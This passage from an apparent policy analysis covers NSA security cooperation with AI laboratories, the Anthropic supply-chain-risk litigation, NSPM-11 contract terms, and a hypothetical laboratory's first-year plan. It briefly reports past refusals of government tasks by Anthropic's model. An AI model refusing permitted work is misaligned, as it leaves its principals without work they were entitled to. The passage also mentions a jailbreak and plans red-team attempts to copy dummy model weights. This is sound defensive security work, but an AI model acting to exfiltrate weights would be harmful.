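The House bill's study would address the dispute over whether companies can reach SL5 alone. The NSA would have to identify any security level that needs "substantial involvement" by the government. It would then describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI inside a highly secure government facility, including how officials would vet staff, protect the weights and respond to emergencies. Some companies might see this as a first step towards a government takeover. The bill partly addresses that worry by stating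 that the request to identify those levels doesn't authorise any regulation.

Section 6601 is much weaker. The NSA must identify weaknesses that hostile states could use to steal or sabotage advanced AI, and must publish guidance, but it has no deadline. The director can choose who receives the guidance and could classify all of it. The House bill's 270-day deadline would have required a final report to Congress by 14 September 2026. None of the agency's main AI publications up to October appears to be the guidance that section 6601 requires.

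The section lets the director collaborate with private companies on the safety and security of AI models while preparing the guidance, and even provide computing resources. The hypothetical laboratory could cite it as a statutory basis for the agency to answer its technical questions, provided that the answers feed into the guidance. The section probably wouldn't cover routine defence of the laboratory's network.

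The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* also describes a change that would let the NSA's director "correlate, evaluate, and disseminate" intelligence related to national security. This might help the agency turn raw intercepts into finished warnings, but it wouldn't require the director to send intelligence to companies.

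### Which route could carry each kind of help

| Help in section 4(c) | Closest existing route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | A Cybersecurity Collaboration Center channel | The company needs a defence connection to join, and sanitising removes detail |
| Joint red-teaming | None of the four; the centre's automated tests come closest | The NSA would have to expose attack techniques |
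| Vetting staff | None of the four; the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates people | A clearance needs a sponsor, and officials can't simply hand over government files |
| Joint research | Open development, as with SELinux | Classified work may stay secret, and the code needs paid maintainers |
| Data-centre protection | Commercial Solutions for Classified designs; a briefing for chip makers like the one on firmware | The NSA doesn't approve commercial sites, and another company may own the building |
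| Support like that for defence contractors | The centre's free services | The department funds them largely to protect its own information |

Trump's order can direct the NSA to support AI companies as it supports contractors, but officials still have to act within the law. The legal basis the agency cites for the centre's exchanges covers the defence industrial base. An AI company without a defence contract should ask the NSA's lawyers which authority they would use instead. If they can't name one, a small defence subcontract may be the quickest way to qualify.

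The phrase "joint AI red-team exercises" needs a definition, because it could mean testing whether a model will help a hacker, using a model to attack a network, or sending people to break into the company and reach its model weights. The hypothetical laboratory wants the third. Its request should identify the systems the team may attack and ask the team to report every step it took, including any it can describe only to engineers with security clearances.

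In distillation cases, the company has records of the suspicious questions, and the NSA may know which foreign organisation controls the accounts that sent them. To match the two, the company would have to send the NSA account details and perhaps customers' conversations, which reverses the usual flow of information. The company should start with technical signs such as payment patterns and network addresses, and check with its lawyers before sending even those.

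### The dispute over Anthropic

The two supply-chain-risk designations of March 2026 followed a dispute over contract terms. The Department of War wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on its two exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The designations allowed the government to stop contractors from using Anthropic's products.

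The department says it can't rely on a supplier that restricts military work. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. "They're definitely supply chain risks," he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He described broader limits than the two exceptions at the centre of the dispute.

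The appeals court in Washington accepted the department's case by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still found a risk, partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited the model's past refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems. The first reason would apply to most companies that train and update their own models.

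Anthropic says the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety. A federal judge in California agreed in August, calling the designation under the other law "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 13 October the company asked the Washington court to rehear its case. It argued that the judges had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relaying Reuters). Anthropic also claims billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has assessed. On 18 November the government urged the full court to deny the rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

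Meanwhile the NSA, which belongs to the same department, kept working with Anthropic. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using the company's model for finding software flaws. In May, according to DW, Michael called that model "a separate national security moment". By June Anthropic's engineers were reportedly showing NSA officials how to use it and build applications with it. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, could not establish whether the agency had used it in live operations.

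The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reported, citing the New York Times, that the two sides were also finalising a contract. It would reportedly bar the model from processing Americans' data and leave out the demand that the model be available for any lawful use. Cooperation survived the dispute partly because the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had personally approved the arrangement as an exception, and partly because the agency's classified networks reportedly lacked enough of the newest chips to run rival models.

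The second break came with the June export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and a related model. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that some analysts learned they would lose the model, though one source thought the agency might still have use of earlier versions. According to The Economist's defence editor, an official explained the loss by saying that the NSA's red teams had received their access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected defenders early use of the model. The government cited national security as the reason for the controls. Anthropic disputed the need for them and attributed them to a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards.

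In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) called the episode a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went. She wants a permanent centre where government and AI companies can share information about threats. Such a centre might have given both sides the same facts before the order, but it wouldn't have stopped officials who had already decided to act.

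The NSA did not start the dispute in either case. Its staff can be sincere about a partnership and still be unable to protect it from the rest of the government.

### The threat to end contracts

NSPM-11 also threatens to end the contracts of companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents this rule alongside its offer of partnerships. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads the threat as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

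The rule makes military sense because a commander can't plan around a system that its maker may switch off, but it could also hinder security. If the laboratory found that intruders had stolen the password for sending updates to a model on a classified network, its engineers would want to cut the connection at once, but they might need approval first. The contract should therefore let the laboratory shut off its own update system in an emergency, provided that the model keeps running and the laboratory tells the agency within, say, an hour.

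Agencies can make temporary exceptions, including for threat intelligence, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Horowitz, a former defence official, thinks the memorandum's language on accountability is sound but doubts people will trust this White House to follow it. A company can rely less on that trust by getting an exception drafted before it needs one.

### The laboratory's first year

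The hypothetical laboratory could proceed in this order, starting on 1 January 2027. Apart from the clearance time, the durations are assumptions.

1. **January.** Cut the number of people who can copy weights from 60 to 20, which needs nobody's help. Write each remaining gap as a separate request.
2. **Late January.** Ask the NSA's AI Security Center which official can sign an agreement, under what authority, and who would take over if the reorganisation moved that official.
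3. **February to April.** Negotiate an unclassified agreement limited to protecting the company's systems and weights. Publish a short description when both sides sign.
4. **April to June.** Try the agreement on three narrow requests: a shielding figure for the accelerator rooms, an opinion on the encryption devices between the two sites, and one test warning sent to the night-time security contact.
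5. **From May.** With a sponsor and a review of foreign investors in hand, apply for clearances for ten engineers. A Top Secret application filed on 1 May would finish around 30 December if it took the average time.
6. **September and October.** Let a government red team attack a copy of the storage system that holds dummy weights.
7. **December.** Renew the agreement, change it or leave.

The order matters because the clearances would arrive only at the end of the year, and an agreement that depended on classified briefings would deliver almost nothing until then. If all three spring requests produced only links to public documents, the laboratory would learn this before spending much on cleared rooms. The sponsor is the least predictable part, and a delay there would push the clearances into 2028 without delaying the rest.

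### Clauses to insist on

The company should keep the security agreement separate from any contract to supply models. Otherwise, a dispute over how the military uses a model could also stop warnings about people trying to steal it. The agreement should commit the NSA to seeking an exception for threat intelligence if another part of the government ends the supply contract.

The NSA should agree to use what it learns about the company's networks only to defend them. It shouldn't pass the information to procurement officials, keep it beyond a fixed period such as 180 days, or ask for customers' conversations under this agreement. Anthropic's NSA contract reportedly includes a clause on Americans' data, which suggests the agency will accept some written limits, although that clause covers use of a model.

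The agreement should have a separate clause on security flaws, because the government's disclosure process exempts some flaws that agencies learn about through partner agreements. The company should ask the NSA to state in that clause that the agreement creates no such exemption. The NSA would then submit any flaw it found through the company's systems to the ordinary review, and the company would remain free to tell the product's maker itself.

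The company should be able to reveal that the agreement exists, what kinds of information it covers and how many warnings it has received. Its researchers should be free to publish unclassified joint work after a review of no more than 30 days. If the agency objects, it should identify the passage and offer wording it would accept.

Either side should be able to leave on 30 days' notice. The agency would then delete the laboratory's data, and the laboratory would return or destroy what the agency gave it. After the agreement ends, the agency should still warn the laboratory of an imminent theft, and the laboratory should still protect any secrets its staff had learned.

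The NSA has legitimate demands of its own. It needs the laboratory to limit who sees a warning, avoid boasting about the partnership in advertising, and report leaks quickly. It also needs to be free to give the same advice to the laboratory's competitors, because an official who promised one company exclusive help would struggle to defend that to Congress.

A statement of intentions, like the memorandum, may not let the company enforce these clauses in court. A contract usually offers some remedy, but it also brings federal contracting rules. On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work or communications with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. They must also withhold communications that officials judge to be privileged. A congressional committee that wants to know whether the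 NSA's help is working should therefore ask the agency directly, and early.

### Counting transfer instead of meetings

Both sides will be tempted to count meetings, because meetings are easy to arrange and nobody has to classify the number. The laboratory should count what its engineers could do afterwards that they couldn't do before. Suppose that its first year produced these invented figures:

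| What the laboratory counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Meetings with officials | 24 |
| Warnings received | 40 |
| Warnings that no commercial service had already sent | 10 |
| New warnings that later blocked a real connection attempt | 4 |
| Technical questions sent to the NSA | 6 |
| Answers that went beyond public documents | 3 |
| Answers that changed a design, purchase or setting | 2 |

A press release could truthfully list 24 meetings and 40 warnings, while the laboratory gained six usable results: four blocked connections and two changed designs. That might still be a good year, since one of the designs could protect the weights for a decade. But if the next year brought 48 meetings and the same six results, the extra meetings would have had no measurable benefit.

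For each question, the laboratory should also record how many days pass before it gets an answer that its uncleared engineers may use. A refusal within a week that names another office is more useful than a promise still unfulfilled after six months. Officials should also log each refusal and the reason for it. The agency needs more staff if most refusals were for lack of time, but Congress will have to make a decision about secrecy if most concerned sources and methods.

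The same record should also include the work the laboratory does for the agency. If the laboratory's engineers spend 2,000 hours a year helping the NSA use its model, and the NSA spends 50 hours on the laboratory's defences, the arrangement is mainly a supply contract, whatever it is called.

The red-team exercise offers the strongest evidence. The laboratory should repeat it after six months with the same budget and the same goal of copying the dummy weights. The original attackers will already know the network, so a second team that is new to the site should try as well. If the new team takes nine days to reach a file that the first team originally reached in three, the defences have probably improved. If it gets there in three days by the same path, the laboratory hasn't acted on the findings of the first exercise.
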